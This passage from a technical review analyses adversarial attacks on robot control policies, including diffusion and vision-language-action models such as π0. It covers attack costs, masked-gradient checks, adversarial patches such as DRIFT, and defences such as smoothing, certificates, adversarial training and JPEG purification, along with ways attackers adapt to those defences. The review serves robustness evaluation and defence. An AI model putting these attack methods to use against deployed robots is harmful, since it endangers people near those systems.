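The opposite effect is also possible. Absolute positions cover a wider range than single movements, so the same error in the network's rescaled output can move the gripper further. Patil and colleagues allowed for this in their targeted attacks by displacing the diffusion policy's target three times as far. It is hard to know which effect is larger without an experiment that holds the type of control fixed.

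Success rates can exaggerate a small difference between policies or hide a real one. Suppose an attack shifts the gripper by 2 cm under one policy and by 3 cm under another. On a task that tolerates 2.5 cm, the first policy always succeeds and the second always fails. On a task that tolerates 1 cm, both always fail. Lift tolerates more error than Square, so the same modest difference in action error could produce a large gap in success rates on Lift and none on Square. Sampling may still have had an effect on Can and Square, but the near-total failures there show that it was too small to prevent most failures at this attack budget.

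VQ-BET is the best comparison for judging how much sampling contributes to robustness. On Lift in the October 2026 results, the diffusion policy kept 0.40 more success than plain behaviour cloning, and VQ-BET kept 0.34 more without a sampler. The 0.06 difference between them is well within the noise. VQ-BET differs from plain behaviour cloning in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause of its advantage. But it clearly shows that a policy can achieve most of the diffusion policy's advantage without repeated denoising.

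There is no good evidence yet that sampling by itself makes a policy harder to attack, though a small benefit remains plausible. Pan and colleagues found that flow matching responded less than regression to small, ordinary changes in the observation. Their comparison controlled for more than the attack studies did, but it didn't include gradient attacks. The next step would be to train the same network once with regression and once with flow matching, using the same demonstrations, encoder, chunk length and type of control. An attacker would then optimise the attack against each policy's final action from several random starts, at budgets small enough that both policies still succeed sometimes, and measure both action error and success rate.

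## What an adaptive attack costs, and how to tell robustness from masked gradients

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular model or defence under test. Against a sampling-based policy, it is slow because it has to account for many sampling steps and random noise. This gives little protection against an attacker who can prepare a perturbation in advance, and is a bigger problem for researchers, who often run weaker tests than they should to save time. Image classification has a long history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones, and the warning signs found there can help identify robot policies that have withstood only weak attacks.

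### Counting the passes

An end-to-end attack with $N$ PGD steps, $m$ noise draws per gradient and $K$ sampling steps needs about

$$N \times m \times K$$

passes through the denoiser, each forwards and backwards. With $N = 50$ and $m = 1$, that is 5,000 passes for a 100-step DDPM sampler, 400 for eight-step DDIM and 50 for a one-step surrogate. Gradient checkpointing adds a second forward run to each pass.

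Measured attack times fall more slowly than these pass counts. The untargeted attacks by Chen and colleagues on Lift took about 70, 6.5 and 1.8 seconds, so using a hundredth of the passes made the attack only about 39 times faster. The first two times fit a formula in which each PGD step takes 20 milliseconds plus 14 milliseconds per sampling step. The formula predicts 1.7 seconds for the surrogate, close to the measured 1.8. The fixed 20 milliseconds is probably spent mostly on the image encoder, which the attacker has to run at every PGD step regardless of the number of sampling steps.

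Noise draws add less time than the formula suggests. PGD steps and sampling steps must run in order because each needs the previous result, but a GPU can process many draws in parallel. Kassis and colleagues did this with up to 128 draws and report speedups of up to 41 times, partly because they stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded.

A per-frame attacker has very little time. At 20 actions per second, a robot that executes eight actions per query needs a new chunk every 0.4 seconds, and π0 needs one every 0.5 or 0.8 seconds. Even the targeted surrogate took 1.3 seconds on the consumer GPU that Chen and colleagues used, which is too slow. Running fewer PGD steps saves time but weakens the attack. In their untargeted tests on Lift, the policy succeeded in 94% of trials after 10 steps per image, 80% after 20 and 66% after 50. Ten steps would take roughly 0.34 seconds, which just fits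 within the 0.4-second interval, but they have almost no effect on the success rate.

A simulator can be paused while the attack runs, so per-frame results from simulation show how badly a policy can fail, but not whether the attack could run fast enough to affect a moving robot. Faster hardware would help the attacker.

### Paying once or paying per frame

A universal perturbation or patch has no such time limit. Tae and Lee ran 500 PGD steps for each patch on a single consumer GPU, then applied it unchanged to 40 tasks. A per-frame attack with 50 PGD steps per image reaches 500 steps after ten queries, or only 50 actions in their set-up, where the robot executes five actions per query.

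Computing time is a much greater obstacle to testing. Suppose a trial lasts 400 actions and the robot executes eight per query, so the attacker must compute 50 perturbations. At 70 seconds each, one trial takes 58 minutes, and 50 trials take about two days. The surrogate takes 1.8 seconds per perturbation, or 75 minutes for all 50 trials. Someone comparing several policies, tasks and budgets will naturally choose the surrogate, or run the end-to-end attack with very few gradients.

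Against image purifiers, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* used 200 PGD steps with 20 noise draws each. That is 80 times as many gradients as in the end-to-end attacks on Lift, if those used one draw for each of their 50 steps. Running the 200-step attack against a 100-step DDPM policy would take 400,000 passes, or about an hour and a half per image if nothing ran in parallel. That is impractical in full trials but possible on a small sample of recorded images. A researcher could compare the action errors from the 200-step and 50-step attacks on that sample, and run only the 50-step attack on the robot if the errors are similar.

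### Faster samplers make attacks cheaper

Developers have shortened their samplers to make robots respond faster, which also reduces the compute needed to attack the policies. An end-to-end attack with 50 PGD steps and one noise draw needs 500 passes against π0, which uses ten sampling steps. ScaleVLA, which Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, uses four, so the same attack needs 200.

Using a shorter sampler probably doesn't reduce robustness much. Yin and colleagues found that 100-step DDPM resisted their patches no better than short DDIM did. *ADBM* reports a similar result for image purifiers, with accuracy under an adaptive attack of 41.2% using 100 DDIM steps and 41.4% using one.

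In large models, the sampler accounts for only part of the computation. Tae and Lee say that attacking only the first of π0's ten steps cuts the computation for optimisation tenfold, but this counts only the part of the model that generates actions. Based on Black and colleagues' timings for π0, a forward pass through the observation and one action step would take about 49 milliseconds, compared with 73 with all ten steps, a saving of about a third. Backward passes would change the exact figures, but they also have to go through the image part of the model.

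ScaleVLA is a more extreme case. It takes a median of 216 milliseconds to produce an action chunk on four data-centre GPUs, and the action generator accounts for only about 70 milliseconds of that. Skipping three of the generator's four sampling steps would save at most a quarter of the total time. A per-frame attack on this model would be slow mainly because of its large vision-language backbone.

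Adding sampling steps for security would not be worth the slowdown. Going from 10 steps to 100 makes the robot's sampling ten times slower at every query. It also increases the computation needed for an end-to-end universal attack, but the attacker does that computation only once, and can avoid the increase by attacking a single step.

### Obfuscated gradients

The standard warning about defences that only make attacks harder to compute comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Gradient masking means that a model looks robust because its gradients are uninformative, although harmful perturbations exist. Obfuscated gradients are a special case, in which the design of the defence causes the masking. Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds:

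- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because an operation has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. IBC's random search has this problem.
- Stochastic gradients vary with random choices made at run time, as they do in a DDPM sampler.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a network that runs repeatedly on its own output.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a formal guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks reduced six of these to between 0% and 9% accuracy and the seventh to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images. The better known, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

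Against randomised defences, the new attacks averaged gradients over many random draws. For operations without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real defence in the forward pass but differentiates a smooth substitute in the backward pass. If a filter returns almost the same image it received, the substitute can be the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged.

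BPDA became a common test for defences that clean images, including diffusion purifiers. But a poor substitute for the defence gives poor gradients, so the test could miss a real weakness. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the identity is a good substitute for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image. It is a poor substitute for diffusion purifiers, which substantially change even clean images.

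### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

DiffPure made diffusion purification prominent in 2022, but new tests soon lowered the estimates of its robustness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* retested several purifiers in 2023 with gradients computed through the defence itself or, where memory ran out, through a shorter version of it. All the results below are for small photographs with an attack budget of 8/255. Of the four defences, only DISCO doesn't use a diffusion or similar score-based model.

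| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

Another defence, SODEF, made the classifier less robust. Without it, the classifier kept 53.7% accuracy under attack. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.8% when the attacker used an adjoint method, but accuracy fell to 49.3% when the attacker used full gradients.

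DiffPure's accuracy depended on the choice of attack as well as the gradients. It was 63.6% under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks widely used to test classifiers, but 46.8% under PGD with averaged gradients.

After correcting the errors in earlier attacks, Kassis and colleagues designed one that brought accuracy close to zero, even with a majority vote over many purified copies. The attack uses low-frequency perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels together and are harder for random noise to drown out. It limits how different the image looks instead of capping the change to each pixel, so its results aren't directly comparable with those for a per-pixel cap of 8/255.

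*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) confirms that a version of DiffPure scores 0.0% under the low-frequency attack, while two newer purifiers score 85% and 90%. The newer purifiers repeatedly adjust the image to make it more typical of clean images. Their results are promising but come from only 64 images, tested three times.

The basic version of TARO kept 88.3% accuracy under PGD with approximate gradients, but only 71.1% under AutoAttack with gradients computed through the whole purification procedure. A version with a learned model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.5% under the same AutoAttack test. That test may still be too lenient, because an older purifier did better under it (74.2%) than under PGD with approximate gradients (65.0%).

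Wesego and Rooshenas warn that attacking a purifier that itself uses gradients requires higher-order gradients, and that ignoring them can severely inflate the measured robustness. The same would apply to an energy-based policy that finds its action by gradient descent.

Computing time still limits these tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) first attacked a diffusion purifier through a simpler network trained to imitate it, which left accuracy at 69%. A second attack started from 64 correctly classified images and reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1% over the last 50 of its 100 PGD steps. It took two data-centre GPUs two days, or about an hour and a half of GPU time per image. *NADD* (2026) reports robustness on only 512 images because adaptive attacks require so much computation.

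Simple defences can take much less effort to break. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as protection for AI agents that read web pages. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression, but 8.3% when the attack took it into account.

### Checks for a robot policy

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds perturbations that gradients miss, a larger perturbation budget doesn't help, and an attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed. Each sign means an attack has done worse than it should. For robot policies, it also helps to compare end-to-end attacks with surrogate attacks, and per-frame attacks with universal ones.

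The table applies some of these checks to published results. It gives the policy's success rate under each attack (or its score, for Push-T), so a lower value means a stronger attack. Values in the third column should never be clearly higher than those in the fourth.

| Comparison | Policy and task | Attack that should be at least as strong | Rival attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end or surrogate, untargeted | Diffusion policy, Lift (Chen and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.62 |
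| End-to-end or surrogate, targeted | Diffusion policy, Lift (Chen and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Per-frame or universal | Diffusion policy, Lift (Patil and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Per-frame or universal | Diffusion policy, Push-T (Patil and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Per-frame or universal | Plain behaviour cloning, Lift (Patil and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Per-frame or universal, untargeted | Diffusion policy, Lift (Chen and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.80 |
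| 50 or 10 PGD steps | Diffusion policy, Lift (Chen and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| White-box or best transferred | Diffusion policy, Can (Patil and colleagues) | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The end-to-end attack was much weaker than the surrogate attack on Lift, and it was weaker again on π0, where it and Tae and Lee's first-step surrogate each had 500 PGD steps. It should have done at least as well, because it optimises the action that the robot executes, while a surrogate attack optimises a stand-in objective.

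A per-frame attacker could add the universal perturbation to every image, so the best per-frame attack is at least as strong as the best universal one. In Patil and colleagues' results, however, the per-frame attack on the diffusion policy is weaker than the universal one on both tasks. Their per-frame figures of 0.25 and 0.23 therefore overstate how much the policy can withstand at that perturbation budget.

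Plain behaviour cloning has no sampler and fails the same check on Lift, so the denoising chain may not be the cause. As with IBC on Push-T, the per-frame perturbations may push the arm in directions that partly cancel, or PGD may have failed to find strong ones. Comparing the action errors on the same images would help separate these explanations. If the per-frame attack causes larger errors but fewer failures, its objective is the problem. If it causes smaller errors, PGD hasn't found strong perturbations. Patil and colleagues relied on success rates and list better measures as future work.

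The surrogate attack on Lift passes the check on PGD steps because it gets stronger with more steps. But the policy's success rate was still falling at 50 steps, so 0.66 is only an upper limit on its robustness to that attack. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

An attacker with an unlimited perturbation budget can replace the whole image, so the attack should do at least as much harm as a blank image. It should make a classifier fail completely. A robot that also reads its joint positions might still succeed in a few easy trials without seeing anything, so a researcher should first measure its success rate with blank images. Comparing the unlimited attack with that baseline would help settle whether the CNN diffusion policy that withstood all four attacks by Chen and colleagues on Lift is robust or was only weakly attacked.

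A white-box attacker can always reuse a perturbation made for another policy, so transferred perturbations should never lower a policy's score more than the white-box attack does. This holds for the diffusion policy on every task that Patil and colleagues tested. For IBC on Push-T, they report two conflicting scores under its own universal perturbation, 0.14 and 0.63. Perturbations made for the other four policies left IBC with scores between 0.24 and 0.47. If 0.14 is correct, the white-box attack was the strongest, as expected. If 0.63 is correct, all four transferred perturbations did more harm than the one made for IBC, and the white-box attack was clearly poor.

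Random perturbations are an even easier rival to beat, yet EDPA failed to beat them on π0.5.

The attacker can't choose the sampler's noise at run time, so a fair test averages over many trials with fresh noise. Reusing the noise from the optimisation would make the policy look weaker than it is, because the perturbation fits those particular draws. Since the attacker can pick the strongest of several perturbations, the test should select it on one set of trials and measure it on another, so that a lucky selection doesn't inflate the result. Tae and Lee's averages over three patches don't show how strong the best patch was.

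A failed check shows that a stronger attack exists, so the policy is less robust than the weaker attack suggested. The cause could be masked gradients, an unsuitable loss, too few PGD steps or a coding error, and the check doesn't distinguish between them. To test whether masked gradients were the cause, a researcher has to correct the gradients, leave the policy and the loss unchanged, and see whether the attack improves.

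Passing every check doesn't prove that a policy is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had started to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every kind of obfuscation. Also, if a per-frame attack and a universal attack both raise the denoiser's error in ways that barely change the final action, they can rank in the expected order while both miss the perturbations that would make the robot fail.

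## Defences and what they cost

Several defences have raised success rates under attack, but almost always against attackers who did not account for the defence. The table lists the main results. Push-T figures are scores, JPEG figures are the share of otherwise solved tasks that the robot still completed, and the rest are success rates.

| Defence | Policy and disturbance | Without defence | With defence | Did the attacker adapt? |
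|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing (Kalra and colleagues) | Diffusion policy, Lift, per-frame PGD | 0.25 | 0.98 | Apparently not |
| Randomised smoothing (Kalra and colleagues) | Diffusion policy, Push-T, per-frame PGD | 0.23 | 0.24 | Apparently not |
| Adversarial training (*RobustVLA*) | π0, 17 disturbances | 0.63 | 0.77 | No gradient attack on images |
| Encoder fine-tuning (Xu and colleagues) | OpenVLA, EDPA patch | 0.00 | 0.34 | Not reported |
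| JPEG compression (Tae and Lee) | Flow-matching VLA, DRIFT patch | about 0 | 0.98 | No |
| JPEG compression (Tae and Lee) | Flow-matching VLA, DRIFT patch | about 0 | 0.71 | Yes |

### Averaging actions over noisy images

In randomised smoothing, the policy runs on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and the robot executes the average action:

$$\tilde\pi(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(o+n_i), \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

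Adding noise to an observation can mask an adversarial pattern while leaving the scene recognisable. In the first version of their paper, Kalra and colleagues averaged across 100 noisy copies, with σ = 0.1 on Lift and 0.05 on Push-T. They chose these noise levels to preserve performance on clean images.

Smoothing undid nearly all the damage on Lift but almost none on Push-T, perhaps partly because it averages sampled actions. Suppose the policy sends the arm round the right of the block (+1) half the time and round the left (−1) the other half. The average of 100 samples is close to 0, which sends the arm straight into the block. Behaviour cloning with squared error fails in the same way.

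Pan and colleagues found only one cluster of actions per image on Push-T, but each noisy copy is a different image and can produce a different action. If the policy switches abruptly from left to right as the scene changes, copies of an image near the switch can fall on both sides of it. If 69% of the copies give +1 and 31% give −1, the average is 0.38, which matches neither route.

The weaker noise on Push-T may matter more than the averaging. The noise's standard deviation was below the attack's budget of 0.0625 on Push-T and above it on Lift. If averaging often sent the arm into the block, it should also have lowered the clean score, and σ was meant to be chosen to protect that score. Executing the sampled chunk closest to most of the others, instead of the mean, would show how much of the problem comes from averaging.

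The paper describes PGD on the ordinary policy and gives no sign that the attack also went through the smoothing. The 0.98 on Lift is therefore evidence of protection only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. An end-to-end attack on the smoothed policy would take 400,000 passes per image, with 40 PGD steps, 100 noisy copies and 100 denoising steps. But an attacker using the denoiser's training loss already draws new denoising noise at every PGD step, and could draw new image noise at the same time with almost no extra computation. The October 2026 version of the paper lists input randomisation as future work.

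Smoothing also multiplies the computation per query by 100. A GPU can process many copies in parallel, but running them one after another would take π0 about 7.3 seconds, far longer than the robot can wait between queries.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

Smoothing can come with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that holds against every attack within a stated limit. Gaussian noise makes a clean image and a slightly altered one statistically hard to tell apart, so the average output can't differ much between them. Let $r$ be the length of the perturbation, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If an action coordinate always lies between −1 and 1, its average over the noise moves by at most

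$$2\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $r = 0.1\sigma$ the limit is 0.08. With a finite number of copies there is some sampling error as well. This guarantee covers the action at one query but not the outcome of the task, because a small shift changes what the camera sees next.

Guarantees for a whole episode come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, build on a method called policy smoothing. The agent adds one random draw of noise to each observation and acts on the result, without averaging any actions. Suppose this noisy agent succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it. If $r$ is now the combined length of all the perturbations in the episode, its probability of success under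 attack is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Since the agent executes a single sampled action, the problem with +1 and −1 doesn't arise. The proof also treats the policy as a black box, so in principle it should apply to a denoising sampler.

The guarantee would cover only perturbations far smaller than the patches that researchers have tested. The version of π0 trained by *RobustVLA* succeeds in 93.8% of trials when the camera images contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.27. If the bound applies and $p$ is 0.938, it guarantees a success rate above 50% only while the perturbation's length $r$ is below about 0.42. A 32 × 32 colour patch that changes every pixel value by 0.5 has a length of about 28 in a single image, and the total length grows with the square root of the number of images.

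Wang and colleagues report that certified rewards fall rapidly to zero as the perturbation limit grows. Their training method raises the certified reward by up to a factor of two, but this is far from enough to offset the fall. The method applies only to agents that choose from a fixed list of actions.

Other certificates may suit robot policies better. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, review ReCePS, which can limit the number of altered values instead of the perturbation's length, which describes a patch more naturally. Another certificate, CROP, averages the *scores* of the possible actions over noisy inputs, then uses the gap between the two best scores to calculate how large a perturbation can be without changing the chosen action.

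Averaging each candidate action's energy over the noisy images would suit an energy-based policy, because the policy would then pick one candidate and never execute a compromise between two routes. However, actions close to the best one have almost the same energy, so the method could at most rule out a jump to a distant action.

*CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence against physical visual attacks on large robot models. It is unclear whether any certificate yet covers a whole rollout of a diffusion, flow-matching or energy-based policy.

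### Training on worst-case actions and images

*RobustVLA* applies adversarial training to π0 by adding two terms to the ordinary flow-matching loss. The first looks for the worst small error $\delta_A$ in a demonstrated action chunk $A$:

$$L_{\text{out}} = \max_{|\delta_A|\le 0.03}\bigl\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau+\tau\delta_A,\,o)-(A+\delta_A-z)\bigr\rVert^2$$

The second looks for the worst image noise $\eta$:

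$$L_{\text{in}} = \max_{|\eta|\le 8/255}\bigl\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,\,\omega(o)+\eta)-(A-z)\bigr\rVert^2$$

As before, $z$ is the starting noise and $\tau$ is the position between noise and action. $L_{\text{out}}$ trains the network to produce a slightly altered demonstration as if it were correct, and $L_{\text{in}}$ trains it to predict the correct velocity from a bad observation. $\omega$ is a corruption such as blur or a reworded instruction, and training favours the kinds that raise the loss most. Three PGD steps find each maximum.

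The next table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO, averaged within each group of disturbances.

| Disturbance | π0 | With $L_{\text{out}}$ only | With $L_{\text{in}}$ only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Errors added to actions (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Camera corruptions (6 kinds) | 62.6 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| All 17 disturbances | 62.6 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 76.6 |

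Training on worst-case actions does not improve average performance on corrupted images, so defence against camera attacks depends on $L_{\text{in}}$. Two camera corruptions, Gaussian noise and dead pixels, account for nearly half of the total improvement. Training on random corruptions gave an average of 61.8%, slightly worse than the original π0.

None of the 17 tests is a gradient attack on the image, so the results are good evidence only of resistance to noise and camera faults. The ablations also never remove the adversarial pixel noise $\eta$ on its own, so they can't show how much it contributes.

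The protection may not extend to the strongest attacks. The pixel budget in training is half that used by Kalra and colleagues, and a DRIFT patch has no pixel limit. The training attack is also weak, with only three PGD steps of 2/255. Training against weak attacks can produce masked gradients, so the trained policy needs testing with more steps and other losses.

The drawback is almost entirely extra computation during training. Each update needs roughly seven to nine forward and backward passes instead of one, and more PGD steps would add to that. At run time the model is as fast as π0, and its clean success rate is only half a percentage point lower.

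### Hardening the image encoder

If the encoder's features stayed the same under attack, the policy would be safe whatever sampler it used. Xu and colleagues fine-tune the encoder $E$ towards this goal, keeping a copy of the original encoder $E_0$ as a reference:

$$\tfrac12\lVert E(o)-E_0(o)\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert E(o^+)-E_0(o)\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, so the rest of the model needs no retraining. The second pulls the features of the patched image $o^+$ back to those of the clean one. The patches come from EDPA, the paper's own attack on the features. Training restarts the patch from random pixels every 1,000 iterations so that the encoder doesn't adapt to just one patch.

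The defence was tested on OpenVLA against patches of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. UPA, like UADA, attacks the model's actions. The success rates below are percentages averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Original encoder | Hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Random | 53.3 | 72.9 |
| EDPA | 0.0 | 34.2 |
| UPA | 2.6 | 38.6 |
| UADA | 2.6 | 21.7 |

Hardening the encoder removes nearly all the harm from random patches and lowers clean success by about 1.5 points. But the robot still fails most of the time against optimised patches, and under UADA it succeeds in only 2.6% of trials on the Long suite. Xu and colleagues don't report making new patches against the hardened encoder, so a fresh attack might be even more effective.

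UADA does more damage than EDPA after hardening, which fits a weakness in the training objective. The squared distance weights every direction in feature space equally, but the action may depend heavily on only a few. Suppose the action depends on one of 1,000 features, and a patch moves each feature by 1, giving a squared distance of 1,000. If hardening cuts that distance to 10 but the whole remaining shift lies in the feature that matters, that feature moves by 3.2 instead of 1. The attack is then about three times as effective, even though the loss has fallen by 99%.

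This matters for flow-matching models because EDPA is much weaker than DRIFT against them. Training an encoder on EDPA patches may leave it unprotected in the directions that DRIFT exploits. A better test would be to train the encoder on patches generated with gradients from the velocity network, then optimise new DRIFT patches against the retrained model. Xu and colleagues tested their defence only on OpenVLA, which has no sampler.

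The method also has trouble when a patch covers something important. The training target then contains the features of an object that the encoder can't see, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge could harm the encoder.

### Cleaning the image before the policy reads it

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can destroy an adversarial pattern while leaving objects recognisable. Tae and Lee compressed the images at five quality settings before passing them to the policy. At quality 75 and above, DRIFT still caused failures on 75 to 100% of otherwise solvable tasks in Spatial and Object. At 50 and below, it caused failures on at most 12% in Spatial, Goal and Object. In Long, the figure was 16 to 21%, even under the strongest compression.

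These attack success rates exclude failures caused by compression alone, because they compare patched and clean trials at the same compression quality. With compression, clean success fell as low as 71%. Without it, the lowest rate for any suite was 87%, so compression can reduce clean success by at least 16 percentage points.

Tae and Lee then included JPEG compression at quality 50 in the patch's optimisation, which raised the attack success rate from 2% to 28.7%. Without compression, the attack almost always succeeded, so the defence still stopped most attacks in this test. But JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to approximate it, as in BPDA, and a better approximation could raise the success rate further.

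More elaborate cleaning can be very slow. BYOVLA, a baseline in *RobustVLA*, looks for irrelevant image regions that affect the policy and uses other large models to edit them out. It raised π0's average success over the 17 disturbances only from 62.6% to 64.0%. RobustVLA takes about 11 seconds per episode and is about 50 times faster than BYOVLA, so BYOVLA would take more than nine minutes per episode.

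A defender could also look for the patch in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word of the instruction draws on each part of the image. In one task that Tae and Lee examined, the area where the patch is placed received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" in a clean trial, and 28 to 33% with the patch present. *RECLAIM* (2026) proposes a patch defence based on attention feedback. Such a defence needs an adaptive test too, since an attacker could add a term to the patch's loss function that penalises drawing attention.

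### Protecting the early steps

Tae and Lee call for defences that protect the earliest denoising steps, but nobody seems to have published one. Protecting only the first step probably wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could optimise the patch against any of the next five instead.

Adversarial training could give more weight to the vulnerable steps. RobustVLA's pseudocode draws $\tau$ from Beta(1.5, 1), which puts only about 3% of training examples in the tenth of the path nearest pure noise. π0's original training reverses this distribution, which puts about 15% there, and RobustVLA's actual code may do the same. Raising that share would be easy and would add no computation at run time. To test whether this helps, a researcher would have to optimise new patches against the retrained model, targeting each of the ten steps in turn as well as the final action.
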